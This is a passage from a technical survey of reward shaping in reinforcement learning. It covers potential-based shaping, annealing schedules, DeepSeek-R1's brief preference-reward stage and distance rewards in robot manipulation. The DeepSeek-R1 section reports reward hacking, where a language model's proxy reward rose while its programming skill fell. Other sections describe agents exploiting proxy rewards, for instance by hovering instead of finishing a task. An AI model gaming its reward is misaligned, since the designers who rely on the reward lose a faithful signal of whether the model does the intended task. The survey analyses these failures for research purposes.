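Given helpful advice, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Φ kept growing more negative during training, so the amount added back was larger in magnitude than the amount the shaping had used earlier, and this discouraged the recommended actions. Behboudian and colleagues instead recommended keeping the advice out of the reward and letting its direct influence on the agent's choices decay to zero.

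### Shaping that depends on the action

Potential-based shaping preserves the best policies by making the total shaping reward independent of the agent's actions. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that this condition is stricter than necessary for a given task. The total can depend on the agent's actions, as long as it never makes a bad action look better than a good one.

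Their method, ADOPS, keeps separate value estimates for the true reward and the proxy. From these it can work out each action's true advantage and its total advantage, which includes the proxy, and it corrects the proxy reward by two rules:

- If the true advantage is negative, it lowers the proxy reward until the total advantage is slightly negative, unless it is already lower.
- If the true advantage is zero or positive, it raises the proxy reward until the total advantage is at least zero.

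Suppose an action has a true advantage of −0.1 and a proxy advantage of +0.4. The total is +0.3, so training would make a bad action more likely. ADOPS subtracts slightly more than 0.3, which makes the total slightly negative. If the true advantage is +0.1 and the proxy advantage is −0.4, ADOPS adds 0.3. The total is then zero, so training neither encourages nor discourages the good action. When the signs already agree, ADOPS leaves the proxy reward unchanged.

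The proof assumes accurate values and a learning algorithm that doesn't settle on a policy when a small change would clearly improve it. The first assumption is a problem when the true reward is sparse, because until the agent finds some, its estimates of true advantage carry almost no information and ADOPS has little basis for its corrections. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a version that phases in the corrections as the estimates improve.

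They tested on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which points are so rare that agents usually need a separate reward for exploring. The proxy was a *novelty bonus*, which rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. None of the earlier methods that preserve the best policies beat the baseline of simply adding this bonus. One of those methods gives the bonus during play and cancels all of it on the last step. To cancel a bonus from N steps earlier, it has to divide that bonus by γᴺ. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, it subtracts about 23,000 times the original bonus, and agents trained this way never scored a point.

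All versions of ADOPS did better than the baseline on average. The improvement was statistically significant for the version that phased in its corrections (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each method). This is decent evidence that a bonus can have a guarantee and still be useful in a hard game, but it comes from one game and one kind of bonus.

### An unchanged optimum can still be hard to reach

The usual objection to potential-based shaping is that it protects a policy the agent may never find.

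Wiewiora showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent learning a table of Q-values with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose Q-values start at the potential. A fixed potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is. It saves time if the guess is good, but the agent has to unlearn it if the guess is bad.

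In theory, the best potential is V*, the true value of each state under the best policy. *Reward Shaping*, another set of course notes, shows that with this choice every state in the shaped task has an optimal value of zero. Each optimal action receives a shaped reward of zero and every other action receives less, so the agent can recognise a good action as soon as it tries one.

Müller and Kudenko gave this potential to an agent in a 25-by-25 grid. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. Starting at 1 makes untried actions look better than the best one, so the agent keeps trying them all. Starting at −1 makes almost any action look good once tried, so the agent sticks with poor ones. When the Q-values started at zero, the agent learned quickly, though its performance took longer to settle.

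Their remedy is to shift the potential by a constant. The first update raises an action's Q-value only if its shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ) times the starting Q-value. The designer can choose a shift so that the shaped reward exceeds this threshold for progress and falls below it for everything else, at least when the changes in potential are large enough. In a version of the grid that pays 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, only the agents with the matching shift learned the best route within 250,000 steps, although all the shifts had the same optimum in theory.

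Rescaling the potential can't achieve the same result. Reaching the goal ends the episode, so the last step subtracts the potential the agent has built up. If that potential is larger than the goal reward, reaching the goal initially looks like a loss to the agent.

The shift has its own problem when episodes end. In another version of the grid, every step gives a reward of −1 and γ is 0.95. The matching shift lowers the potential of every non-final state by about 20, but final states must stay at zero. Any ending, even running out of time in the wrong place, therefore looks like a gain of about 20. Some agents learned quickly, while others kept returning to a square where a previous episode had timed out.

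Using distance as the potential causes a related difficulty. Suppose the bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal in metres, with γ = 0.99. At 1,000 metres, standing still earns 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10. A metre of progress earns 10.99, and a metre in the wrong direction earns 9.01. The totals still cancel in the long run, but in the short run the agent gets a positive reward for everything it does and has to learn from the small differences between these rewards.

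### Potentials from a model that looks at pictures

The case for the guarantee is stronger when proxies are often wrong. For example, in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learned potentials from the judgements of vision-language models, which take images and text as input. The models were fairly small, with 8 and 16 billion parameters.

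The model receives a short description of the task and two camera images of a simulated robot, and picks the image that shows more progress. A second network learns from these choices to score each image. The program maps the score to the range from 0 to 0.9, which keeps it below the goal reward of 1, and sets it to zero in final states. Whenever the network changes, the program recalculates the shaping for all stored experience.

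The true reward was 1 for every step in which the object was in its goal position. Across seven tasks, such as opening a window or a microwave, the model's choices were right between 48% and 75% of the time. Always picking the same image would have been right 49.5% of the time. On all five tasks where the model's choices were better than chance, the shaped agents still learned faster than agents with only the true reward. On the other two, they improved slightly. Each result is an average of five runs.

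The most useful comparison is with an agent that received the learned score as a plain extra reward. Adding the score this way worked about as well on two tasks but interfered with learning on three others. Both agents' proxies came from much the same source, so this is fairly direct evidence that the way of combining the rewards kept the model's mistakes from doing lasting damage.

The researchers also replaced the model with an artificial judge whose accuracy they could set, and trained 20 agents at each accuracy level on a door-opening task. The agents learned faster when the judge was right at least 60% of the time. Below 50%, they started more slowly than agents without shaping. But even when every judgement was wrong, they still learned the task and eventually overtook the unshaped agents. Wrong judgements can't have guided them to the handle, so part of the benefit probably came from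 more varied exploration. This makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement in the main experiment came from the model's judgement.

### Shortening the horizon

A good potential can also shorten the reward horizon, which is the number of steps over which the agent must plan. Harutyunyan and colleagues cite a 2003 proof of this by Ng. In 2021, Cheng and colleagues introduced heuristic-guided reinforcement learning (HuRL), a training method built on this idea.

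HuRL starts with a *heuristic* h(s), an estimate of a state's long-term value that comes from expert knowledge or earlier data. It also uses a number κ between 0 and 1, and changes both the reward and the discount factor:

new reward = r + (1 − κ)γh(s′), new discount factor = κγ

With κ = 0, the agent looks one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. Setting κ = 1 removes the heuristic and restores the original task. If γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.9, the discount factor becomes 0.891, and the horizon, commonly measured as 1 / (1 − discount factor), falls from 100 steps to about 9.

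By the 1999 theorem, adding the potential-based term κγh(s′) − h(s) to HuRL's reward can't change its best policies. The resulting reward is r + γh(s′) − h(s), so HuRL is equivalent to ordinary potential-based shaping with γ in the shaping term, followed by training with the smaller discount factor κγ. Because the two discount factors differ, the potentials don't fully cancel, and the heuristic's errors can change the best policy.

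For example, suppose the agent can either reach a goal that gives a reward of 1 at step 20 or enter a dead end that gives no reward. The heuristic is 0 on the way to the goal but wrongly assigns the dead end a value of 0.8. With κ = 0.9, staying in the dead end is worth about 0.73 and going to the goal about 0.11, so the best policy is to enter the dead end and stay there. With κ = 0.99, the dead end is worth 0.40 and the goal 0.68. HuRL raises κ during training so that the heuristic guides early learning and the true reward determines the final policy.

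If h is exactly the true value V*, the best policy stays the same at every κ. With any other heuristic, a shorter horizon may speed up learning but introduce some bias, and the designer has to decide how quickly to phase out the heuristic. The paper on HEPO, a method that uses the true reward as a constraint, later tested both HuRL and ordinary potential-based shaping as baselines.

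## Simulated wrestlers, DeepSeek-R1 and weights that change during training

HuRL phases out its heuristic during training, and a designer can do the same with any proxy by lowering its blending weight to zero. The agent gets help while it is still unskilled, and its last updates use only the true reward. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (Bansal, Pachocki et al., 2017) used this method to train pairs of simulated fighters.

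In their sumo task, two agents meet in a round arena, and each tries to knock the other over or push it out. The winner receives 1,000 points and the loser −1,000, and a draw costs both agents 1,000. An untrained humanoid can't even stand, and Bansal and colleagues found that their agents could not learn from the result alone. They therefore added a dense reward. On every step, a humanoid gained 5 points if its body was above a certain height and lost 5 if it wasn't. It also lost points for effort, for hard impacts and for its distance from the centre of the ring. The reward at step t was

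r_t = α · s_t + (1 − α) · [t = T] · R

where s_t is the dense reward, R is the result, and the square bracket equals 1 on the last step T and 0 before it. The weight α fell in a straight line to zero over the first 500 iterations of training, or the first 1,000 in a penalty shoot-out task. The dense reward was present for only about 10–15% of a typical run.

The weight on the result also rises as α falls, so λ in the general formula corresponds to α / (1 − α). This is 1 when α is 0.5 and about 0.11 when α is 0.1.

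A simplified example shows the schedule's effect. Suppose a humanoid can stand safely in the middle until a 500-step bout ends in a draw, or attack and settle the bout at step 100 with an even chance of winning. With the researchers' γ of 0.995, standing earns about 918 in dense reward and −82 from the draw. Attacking earns 394 in dense reward and, on average, nothing from the result. Attacking is the better choice only when α is below about 0.13. If α starts at 1, that happens after about 430 of the 500 iterations. If both rewards stay at full weight, standing earns 837 and attacking earns 394, so standing remains the better choice however long training lasts.

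Bansal and colleagues also trained agents with that permanent sum. At intervals during training, they played these agents against annealed ones, averaging the results over 800 games each time, and the annealed agents won by a clear margin. Without annealing, the sumo agents learned only to stand and move towards the centre. In the shoot-out, the goalkeeper learned to stay on its feet but not to defend. The kicker walked the ball towards the goal, and a goalkeeper trained with annealing stopped it easily.

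These matches are good evidence that annealing beats a permanent sum in these games, but they don't measure how far the annealed agents fell short of the best possible fighters. Bansal and colleagues also deliberately kept one bias in the goalkeeper's reward. A successful save always earned 500 extra points for touching the ball and another 500 for finishing upright, because these bonuses made the saves look more realistic.

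### How long to keep the proxy

Later work kept the dense reward for much longer. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *CompetEvo*, trained simulated ants, bugs and spiders whose leg sizes could change along with their tactics. After about 100 epochs of practice in basic movement, they used nearly the same formula:

R = κR_dense + (1 − κ)R_result, with κ = max((1,000 − t) / 1,000, 0)

where t is the training epoch. Their sumo agents trained for 2,000 epochs, so the second half depended on the result alone. In their other task, each agent tries to reach a line behind its opponent, and training lasted only 1,000 epochs. There κ reached zero just as training stopped, which left no time for the result alone to correct what the dense reward had taught.

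The early practice was also meant to encourage physical contact, since a spider might otherwise learn to jump over its opponent. But jumping over the opponent is a valid way to win that race. Designers who object to a winning tactic do better to penalise it in the true reward, because an agent trained on the result alone has an incentive to rediscover it.

Some designers use dense and sparse rewards in separate stages of training. In the sumo task of *HARL-A* (2025), a benchmark for contests between robots, a four-legged robot first uses dense rewards to learn to walk and reach a goal. In the last stage, its reward depends only on which team leaves the ring.

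All these schedules assume that the proxy is most useful at the start. A proxy that the program learns during training can be at its worst then. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Connectivity to Rewards*, trained agents with two levels, where a high-level policy picks a subgoal and a low-level policy tries to reach it. As the agent explores, the program records which states lead to which in a directed graph, a network of one-way links. A neural network learns from the graph to predict how easily the agent can get from one state to another, and the dense reward favours subgoals that look easy to reach. Early in training the graph covers only a small region, so Zhang and colleagues used a schedule with five stages:

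| Episodes | Weight λ on the dense reward |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2,000 | 0 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | rises from 0 to 1 |
| 4,000 to 15,000 | 1 |
| 15,000 to 17,000 | falls from 1 to 0 |
| 17,000 to 20,000 | 0 |

The dense reward is small even at λ = 1, because λ multiplies coefficients of 0.005 and 0.01. With γ = 0.99, an endless run of perfect subgoal scores would give the high-level policy a discounted return of about 0.5, while reaching the goal of a maze gives a reward of 1.

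Adding the dense reward to one existing method raised its average success rate over ten runs from 56% to between 75% and 77% on a task in which a robot arm pushes an object to a target. Zhang and colleagues compared schedules on the same task and found that giving the dense reward full weight from the first episode slowed learning, and that keeping the weight high until the end gave worse results than fading it out. These results support both starting below full weight and fading the weight out later, though only on one task.

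Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the dense reward changes which policy is best, and that it may still affect the agent through exploration and stored experience after λ reaches zero. Their schedule also leaves another proxy in place, because λ does not multiply the low-level policy's reward for being closer to its subgoal. That reward is based on straight-line distance, even if there is a wall in the way.

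### DeepSeek-R1 adds its proxy at the end

DeepSeek-AI changed its rewards over time for a different reason. A program can check a maths answer, but no simple rule can score a poem or a piece of advice. DeepSeek-AI left such requests out of reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, and that model was weak at writing and general questions. For R1, the company added learned reward models but used them only briefly.

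DeepSeek-AI trained the helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3, judged each pair four times. DeepSeek-AI kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of winning and losing answers so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. It trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe.

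According to the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the model spent the first 1,300 steps of the last reinforcement-learning stage on reasoning problems with rule-based checks. The designers added general prompts and preference rewards only for the final 400 steps. This order is the reverse of annealing, so the final objective includes the proxy's errors, and they rely on stopping before the model has learned to exploit those errors.

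Answers to reasoning problems mostly received a rule-based score, while answers to general requests mostly received a preference score. The proxy's effective weight therefore depended on the share of general prompts in each batch and on how GRPO normalised the scores, rather than on a single λ.

DeepSeek-AI says it kept the phase short because of reward hacking. In a supplementary experiment with the helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while the language model's performance fell on Codeforces, a programming-contest site. This shows that the proxy could improve while a skill the designers cared about got worse. It is weaker evidence that the model was exploiting mistakes in the helpfulness scores, because Codeforces doesn't measure helpfulness. Training on general requests might have reduced the model's programming skill even if every score had been right.

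The final model did not show such a decline over the whole stage:

| Benchmark | Before the last stage | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Codeforces rating | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 95.4% | 97.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 62.1% | 87.6% |
| Arena-Hard (general requests) | 75.6% | 92.3% |

These scores were measured only at the start and end of the stage. Programming scores may have risen over the first 1,300 steps and then fallen by a smaller amount over the last 400, so the proxy could have done some damage that the table doesn't show.

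The large gains on general requests may also overstate the improvement that people would notice. GPT-4 Turbo, another language model, judged both benchmarks, and DeepSeek-V3 used Arena-Hard's own prompt format to produce the verdicts for the helpfulness model. Some of the gain may therefore reflect preferences that the two judges share.

DeepSeek-AI was less wary of some extra rewards than others. Throughout R1's reinforcement learning, it added a reward for the share of words in the target language, because the model tended to mix English and Chinese. In a test on a smaller model, this reward kept the language consistent, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly reduced programming scores. The company accepted that loss to make answers readable. The model also has little room to exploit this reward, because the easiest way to raise it is to write in the target language, as the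 designers intended.

### Learning the task before the refinements

Robotics researchers have tested a similar order more systematically. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, trained agents in two stages. In the first, an agent received only a base reward for completing its task. In the second, it received

r = r_base + w · r_aux

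where the auxiliary reward r_aux concerns how the agent does the task. In 15 simulated control tasks it was a penalty for large actions. For a mobile robot it covered speed, smooth movement and staying near a planned path.

In this case the full sum defines success, so the auxiliary reward is a real part of the goal. But an agent can satisfy it without doing the task, for instance by hardly moving. Some agents that trained on the full reward from the start never learned tasks such as spinning an object or running, and got most of their reward from the auxiliary term. The two-stage agents did as well or better on almost every task, and the benefit was largest when w was high. Each result is an average of four runs.

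A penalty for failure can also be too strong early in training. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated two-legged walker on a course with obstacles. The walker earns reward for moving forward and loses reward for falling. Before training, it is much more likely to fall than to make progress, so it learns to stand still. When the researchers raised the weight on the falling penalty from 0.01 to 1 during training, the walkers made significantly more progress early on, across ten runs. Walkers trained without this change also learned to walk eventually, but took longer.

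They found the cause by measuring each reward's *influence*, or how much the direction of the policy's update changes if that reward is left out. This comes close to measuring effective weight directly. A large reward can have little influence if the agent expects about the same amount of it whatever it does. Early in training, the falling penalty had much more influence than the reward for progress, and later the order reversed. In a second task, landing a spacecraft, the reward for a successful landing had almost no influence at first. Several shaping rewards kept a large influence until the end, even though the designers never changed the weights.

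### Why a zero weight may not restore the policy

Once the proxy's weight is zero, the training objective is J_true again, but the policy still starts with what it learned from the proxy. A curriculum is meant to carry over this learning, and performance dropped substantially when Freitag and colleagues reset the agent's network weights between the two stages. Carrying it over can also preserve the proxy's bias.

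The policy may be in a local optimum, where every small change makes the true return worse although a large change would improve it. Suppose a wrestler has to lean and step at the same moment to push its opponent out. If it does both it wins and gets 1, if it does only one it falls and gets −1, and if it does neither it stays standing and gets 0. Let x be the probability that it leans and y the probability that it steps, with the two choices independent. The average return is

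J = xy − x(1 − y) − y(1 − x) = 3xy − x − y

Raising x changes J at a rate of 3y − 1, so leaning more often helps only if the agent already steps more than a third of the time. Likewise, stepping more often helps only if the agent already leans more than a third of the time.

An untrained agent with x = y = 0.5 loses more often than it wins, but its updates raise both probabilities and it learns to attack. If a dense reward for standing first lowers both probabilities to 0.05, then even after that reward's weight reaches zero, training on the true reward alone lowers them further. The agent settles on standing still, with a return of 0 instead of 1.

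In other cases the true reward would correct the policy, but the agent no longer explores enough to receive it. Suppose the robot that learned to hover with its cup spends 60 steps of each episode near the shelf, lets go with a probability of one in 100,000 per step, and places the cup successfully one time in five when it lets go. Letting go is better than hovering once λ is zero, but the robot will see a success only about once in 8,300 episodes.

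An outdated value estimate can add to the delay. At λ = 0.01, hovering earned the robot 0.60 and letting go earned 0.25, given its 20% success rate. When λ drops to zero, the correct values become 0 for hovering and 0.20 for letting go, but the network still predicts the old ones. It has to learn from new experience that hovering no longer earns reward, and any old rewards in the replay buffer slow this down.

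This last problem has a fairly simple remedy. Freitag and colleagues store both the base reward and the full reward for every step, so the agent can reuse old experience with the new reward. For their mobile robot, deleting the stored experience at the switch made performance much worse. MacGlashan and colleagues go further and learn a separate value for each reward, then add them up with the current weights:

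Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + …

For the cup robot, hovering has a true value of 0 and a proxy value of 60, while letting go has a true value of 0.20 and a proxy value of 5. Changing the proxy's weight from 0.01 to 0 moves letting go ahead of hovering with no relearning. But the separate values describe only the current policy, so they don't show how well the robot would do after more practice at letting go.

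### Following the clock or the agent's progress

Most of these designers fixed their schedules in advance. This is easy to do, but a slow learner may lose the proxy reward before it can learn without one, while a fast learner wastes training on a proxy it no longer needs.

A steady fall in the weight also doesn't produce a steady change in behaviour. The cup robot with a 20% success rate earns more by hovering until λ drops below 0.2/55, or about 0.0036. If λ falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over 1,000 episodes, hovering remains the better choice until the last four episodes. Nearly all the correction has to happen after the weight reaches zero, so designers need to leave time for it, as Bansal and colleagues did.

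Freitag and colleagues switch to the full reward based on the agent's progress. Their agent has a critic, which predicts the value of actions, and an actor, which chooses actions with high predicted values. The switch happens once the actor's loss has stayed below a threshold for 20 steps in a row. In one of their two algorithms, this loss is the negative of the critic's predicted value, so the switch happens when the predicted value is high.

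They compared this rule with switching at fixed points, after an eighth, a third or a half of training, on three tasks. The automatic switch did as well or better and reached good policies sooner. The timing of the switch mattered more than how gradual it was. On the mobile robot, phasing in the full reward over 50,000 or 100,000 steps worked about as well as switching at once.

On one hard task, the rule triggered the switch late or never, so some agents never trained on the full reward. The critic's prediction also only estimates the reward it trains on, so if designers used such a rule to phase out a faulty proxy, an agent that had learned to exploit the proxy would appear ready. Measured true return is a safer trigger where there is enough of it to measure.

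### Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping

Another way to avoid outdated values is to keep the proxy out of the reward from the beginning, as Behboudian and colleagues recommended. In their method, Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping (PIES), the agent learns Q(s, a) from the true reward alone. It separately learns Φ(s, a) from the advice, as in the 2015 method for turning advice into a potential. When it isn't exploring at random, it takes the action with the highest

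Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

Φ is computed from the advice with its sign reversed, so subtracting Φ favours the recommended actions. The weight ξ starts at 1 and drops by 1/C after each episode, so after C episodes the advice has no direct influence and the agent is an ordinary learner with the true reward.

PIES still found the best route on the four-square grid when the advice led away from the goal. With helpful advice, it learned slightly faster on this small grid than an agent without advice. It also learned faster on the 20-by-20 grid and the pole-balancing task.

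The choice of C makes these results look a little better than they would in practice. On the small grid, Behboudian and colleagues used C = 5 for the bad advice and C = 50 for the good advice, after testing several values for each. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way, and risks wasting training on bad advice that lasts too long or ending good advice too soon for it to help much.

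PIES does not remove every lasting effect of the proxy either. The advice determines which actions the agent tries, and the algorithm in these tests learns the value of the behaviour it is currently following. When ξ reaches zero, Q therefore holds the true returns of an agent that was taking advice, and the agent has to keep exploring to correct them. This is easy in a small grid but may not be in a task like the cup and the shelf.

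### A small test on reasoning models

There is less evidence on schedules for language models. In *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid*, Sahoo (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on school mathematics problems with four versions of the reward. The "hard" version gave 1 for a correct answer plus a small bonus for the right format. The "continuous" version combined closeness to the right number, the model's confidence in its own text, signs of reasoning such as length and words that mark steps, and agreement between the reasoning and the answer. The other two were hybrids, one moving from hard to continuous and the other from continuous to hard, with weights that changed linearly between steps 50 and 150 of 200.

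| Reward | Accuracy on 100 test problems |
|---|---|
| Hard throughout | 40% |
| Continuous throughout | 28% |
| Continuous, then hard | 33% |
| Hard, then continuous | 33% |

Sahoo's results hardly support the abstract's claim that the hybrids trained faster and more stably than either pure version. The hybrids and the continuous version first reached their best accuracy at step 4, and the hard version reached its best at step 5. Of the four versions, the continuous one had the most stable rewards, and the hybrid that ended on the hard reward had the least stable.

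The accuracy figures are suggestive at best. They come from a single run of each version, and with 100 test problems the gap between 40% and 33% is about one standard error. If the gap is real, it fits the idea that early training on a proxy can hurt later performance. But the model that ended on the hard reward trained on that reward alone for only 50 steps, and a longer run might have closed the gap.

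## Distance-to-goal rewards in robot manipulation

When a robot has to move an object to a target, the remaining distance is an obvious proxy reward. The push task in *AnyBody* (2025), a benchmark for controlling robots of different designs, uses the usual pair of rewards. At every step the robot receives the negative of the distance between the object and the target, and it receives a single reward of 1 when the object comes close enough. A simulator stores the position of every object, so calculating the distance takes almost no computation.

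### A wall in the way

Suppose a block lies on a table 30 cm from its target, with a 20 cm high wall between them, 10 cm from the target. Pushing the block to the wall cuts the distance to 10 cm. To get it any closer, the robot has to lift the block over the wall, and at the top the block is √(10² + 20²), or about 22 cm, from the target. Every small movement away from the foot of the wall therefore lowers the reward, so the foot is a local optimum.

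Let the robot get there with 40 steps left. It needs 10 steps to lift the block and 10 more to bring it down on the target. With distances in metres and no discounting:

- Crossing the wall costs about 2.55 in distance and earns 1 for success, a total of −1.55.
- Leaving the block at the wall for all 40 steps gives −4.
- Lifting the block to the top, failing to cross and lowering it again gives about −4.96.

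Crossing is by far the best policy, so the distance reward has not changed the optimum. But an attempt is worth making only if it succeeds more than about 28% of the time. Early in training the robot succeeds far less often, so it learns to stop trying, like the robot that hovered with its cup. If the designer uses the distance as a potential, the penalties cancel over a whole episode, but the robot still receives them while it lifts the block.

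Designers can also write a reward that guides the robot around the obstacle. In *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of simulated manipulation tasks, the rewards for the wall tasks guide the object to a midpoint, either above the wall if the robot has to lift the object or beside the wall if it has to push. This works only if the designer knows where the wall is.

### The distance rewards that failed in 2017

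In *Hindsight Experience Replay*, Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) found with a simulated robot arm that a distance reward can also fail when there is no wall. The arm had three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slid to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The true reward was 0 when the object was within a set tolerance of its target and −1 otherwise.

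They then replaced this reward with four distance rewards: minus the distance, minus its square, and the reduction in each over one step. No agent solved any of the tasks with any of these rewards. Rescaling the distances, capping large ones, and adding a term that drew the gripper towards the object did not help.

Andrychowicz and colleagues suggested two reasons why distance rewards can work poorly. First, success depends on whether the object is within the tolerance at the end of the episode, which is quite different from minimising its distance to the goal throughout. Second, the distance reward penalises clumsy contact. An arm that can't yet control the box may push it the wrong way, and some agents learned not to touch it.

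With the sparse reward, agents solved all three tasks almost perfectly once they used *hindsight relabelling*. After a miss, the program stores the episode again with the target moved to a place the object reached and recalculates the reward, so the miss becomes a success for the new target. Because the policy takes the target as an input, what it learns about one target helps with others. The relabelled rewards are still true rewards, so the method needs no proxy. On a physical arm, one policy trained this way succeeded in 2 of 5 trials, and in 5 of 5 after retraining with noise in the observed positions.

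The comparison tests only the proxy, because the distance rewards replaced the true reward instead of adding to it. The sparse reward also failed on all three tasks without relabelling. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried only simple formulas, and noted that successful rewards for difficult manipulation tasks were usually more complicated, such as a five-term reward for stacking bricks.

### Pairs of episodes that avoid each other

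Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, kept the distance reward but stopped it from trapping agents in local optima. They started from a reward that comes once per episode. It is 1 if the agent ends close enough to the goal, and minus the final distance if it doesn't. Every success outscores every failure, so the best policy stays the same if the agent can reach the goal reliably. (If it can't, the best policy may change. A policy that succeeds half the time and otherwise ends 3 units away averages −1, while one that always stops half a unit short averages −0.5.)

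Their method, Sibling Rivalry, runs two episodes with the same policy, start and goal. Each episode treats the other's final state as a place to avoid, and a failed episode gets

r′ = min[0, −(distance to the goal) + (distance to the other episode's final state)]

In the wall example, suppose one episode ends with the block at the foot of the wall and the other with it at the top. The plain distance reward is −0.10 for the foot and −0.224 for the top, so it favours the foot. Sibling Rivalry adds the distance between the two final states, 0.20, which raises the reward for the top to −0.024. It leaves the episode that ended closer to the goal out of the update, unless that episode reached the goal or the two ended very near each other. If both episodes end at the foot, each gets −0.10. So while most episodes end at the foot, ending at the top earns more.

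The proxy also fades as the agent improves, without a schedule. If one episode in a pair reaches the goal and the other fails, the two distances in the formula are nearly equal, so the failed episode gets a reward of about zero, as it would from the sparse reward. The distance therefore affects the reward only when both episodes fail, which happens in 25% of pairs when the agent succeeds half the time and in 1% when it succeeds 90% of the time.

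Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry in mazes, on a grid of pixels and in the game Minecraft, but not on a robot arm. In two mazes, one of them for a simulated four-legged robot, agents with the plain distance reward never reached the goal. Agents with Sibling Rivalry reached it in all five runs in each maze. Agents with hindsight relabelling reached it in one of five runs in the simpler maze and three of five in the other.

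In the pixel task, the agent had to copy a pattern by switching pixels on and off. There were no obstacles, but a random switch usually made the copy worse, so agents with the plain distance reward learned to leave the pixels alone, much as the robot arms had learned not to touch the box. Sibling Rivalry and relabelling both solved this task.

When a policy nearly always succeeds, little of its reward comes from the proxy, so there is little reason to expect lasting bias. But an agent whose success rate stays low still trains mostly on the proxy. In U-shaped mazes with severe local optima, success depended strongly on choosing a good threshold for when to include the closer episode.

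### A staged reward, term by term

Designers often split a manipulation task into stages and reward each one. A current example comes from the open-source robot simulator that Tao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *ManiSkill3*, introduced. In one of its basic tasks, an arm has 50 steps to pick up a cube, bring it within 2.5 cm of a goal point and hold still. The reward in ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.pick_cube* adds four terms:

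- Reaching gives 1 − tanh(5 × distance from gripper to cube).
- Grasping gives 1 while the gripper holds the cube.
- Placing gives 1 − tanh(5 × distance from cube to goal), but only while the gripper holds the cube.
- Stillness gives 1 − tanh(5 × joint speed), but only while the cube is within 2.5 cm of the goal.

Each distance term uses tanh, so that it equals 1 at zero distance and is close to 0 far away. Lifting has no term of its own, because raising the cube towards a goal in the air already increases the placing term. When the task succeeds, the program replaces the sum with 5.

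| Situation, with distances in metres | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Gripper 0.10 from the cube | 0.54 |
| Cube in the gripper, 0.30 from the goal | 2.09 |
| Cube in the gripper, 0.10 from the goal | 2.54 |
| Cube in the gripper, 0.03 from the goal | 2.85 |
| Cube at the goal, arm moving slightly too fast | up to 3.24 |
| Success | 5 |

Each stage gives more than the one before it, so the reward leads the arm through the task in the right order. Whether it also encourages the arm to finish depends on what happens after success. Suppose the arm holds the cube 3 cm from the goal with 30 steps left and could finish on the next step. Ignoring discounting, it can expect:

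| Choice | If success ends the episode | If the episode continues |
|---|---|---|
| Finish at once and stay there | 5 | 150 |
| Hover until time runs out | 86 | 86 |
| Hover for 29 steps, then finish | 88 | 88 |

If success ends the episode, hovering earns about 17 times as much as finishing at once. With discounting, hovering still earns more for any γ above about 0.43. Waiting until the last step to finish earns the most, but the task's standard observations don't include the time left, so the arm can't time its finish this way. If the episode continues after success, finishing at once is clearly best.

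By default, ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.sapien_env* marks an episode as over when the robot succeeds. ManiSkill's *Setup* guide describes an option to continue the episode after success and recommends it for evaluation. *Staggered Environment Resets Improve Massively Parallel On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses settings based on ManiSkill's baseline, which let episodes end early in training but not in evaluation. Ending training episodes at success can make hovering more rewarding than finishing the task. But a learning algorithm can remove this incentive by valuing the last state as though the episode had continued, so the table shows a possible incentive, not how trained arms behave.

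The problem is worse when the task requires letting go of an object. In ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.tabletop.stack_cube*, the arm has to put one cube on another and release it. Success gives a reward of 8, but holding the cube in place without releasing it gives about 6.75 per step. If success ends the episode, holding on for two steps earns more than finishing. If the episode continues, dropping the cube cuts the reward to at most 2, so letting go is worthwhile only if it works at least about 80% of the time (assuming the arm has no time to pick the cube up again).

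*SCoCaT* (2026), a paper on spacecraft docking, proves that if a craft can earn reward beside a goal and entering the goal ends all further reward, hovering beside it is better than entering. A safety rule can also make hovering the better choice. In the docking task, hovering earned 99% as much reward per step as staying at the goal, and treating a breach of the speed limit as a 30% chance of ending the episode cut the goal's value to 2.3% of what it had been.

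With a negative distance reward, the robot gains nothing by hovering near the goal instead of finishing. Under AnyBody's two rewards, hovering 3 cm away for 30 steps adds up to a penalty of 0.9, while finishing ends the penalty and earns 1. A much larger success reward can also help, though its size varies widely between benchmarks. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), the original pick-and-place reward in Meta-World rose to about 1,200 on success, but its replacement stops at 10. Results from two papers on the same Meta-World task may therefore come from training on very different proxy rewards.

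### LaGEA gives guidance only on failures

Staged rewards need exact positions, which a robot with only a camera doesn't have. A vision-language model can judge the images instead, but it makes more mistakes. *LAGEA* (Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model of this kind to explain failures. After each episode, the model reviews several frames and fills in a fixed form about what went wrong. *LAGEA* then scores how closely each state matches the goal and the feedback, and turns changes in these scores into a dense reward r̃ between −1 and 1.

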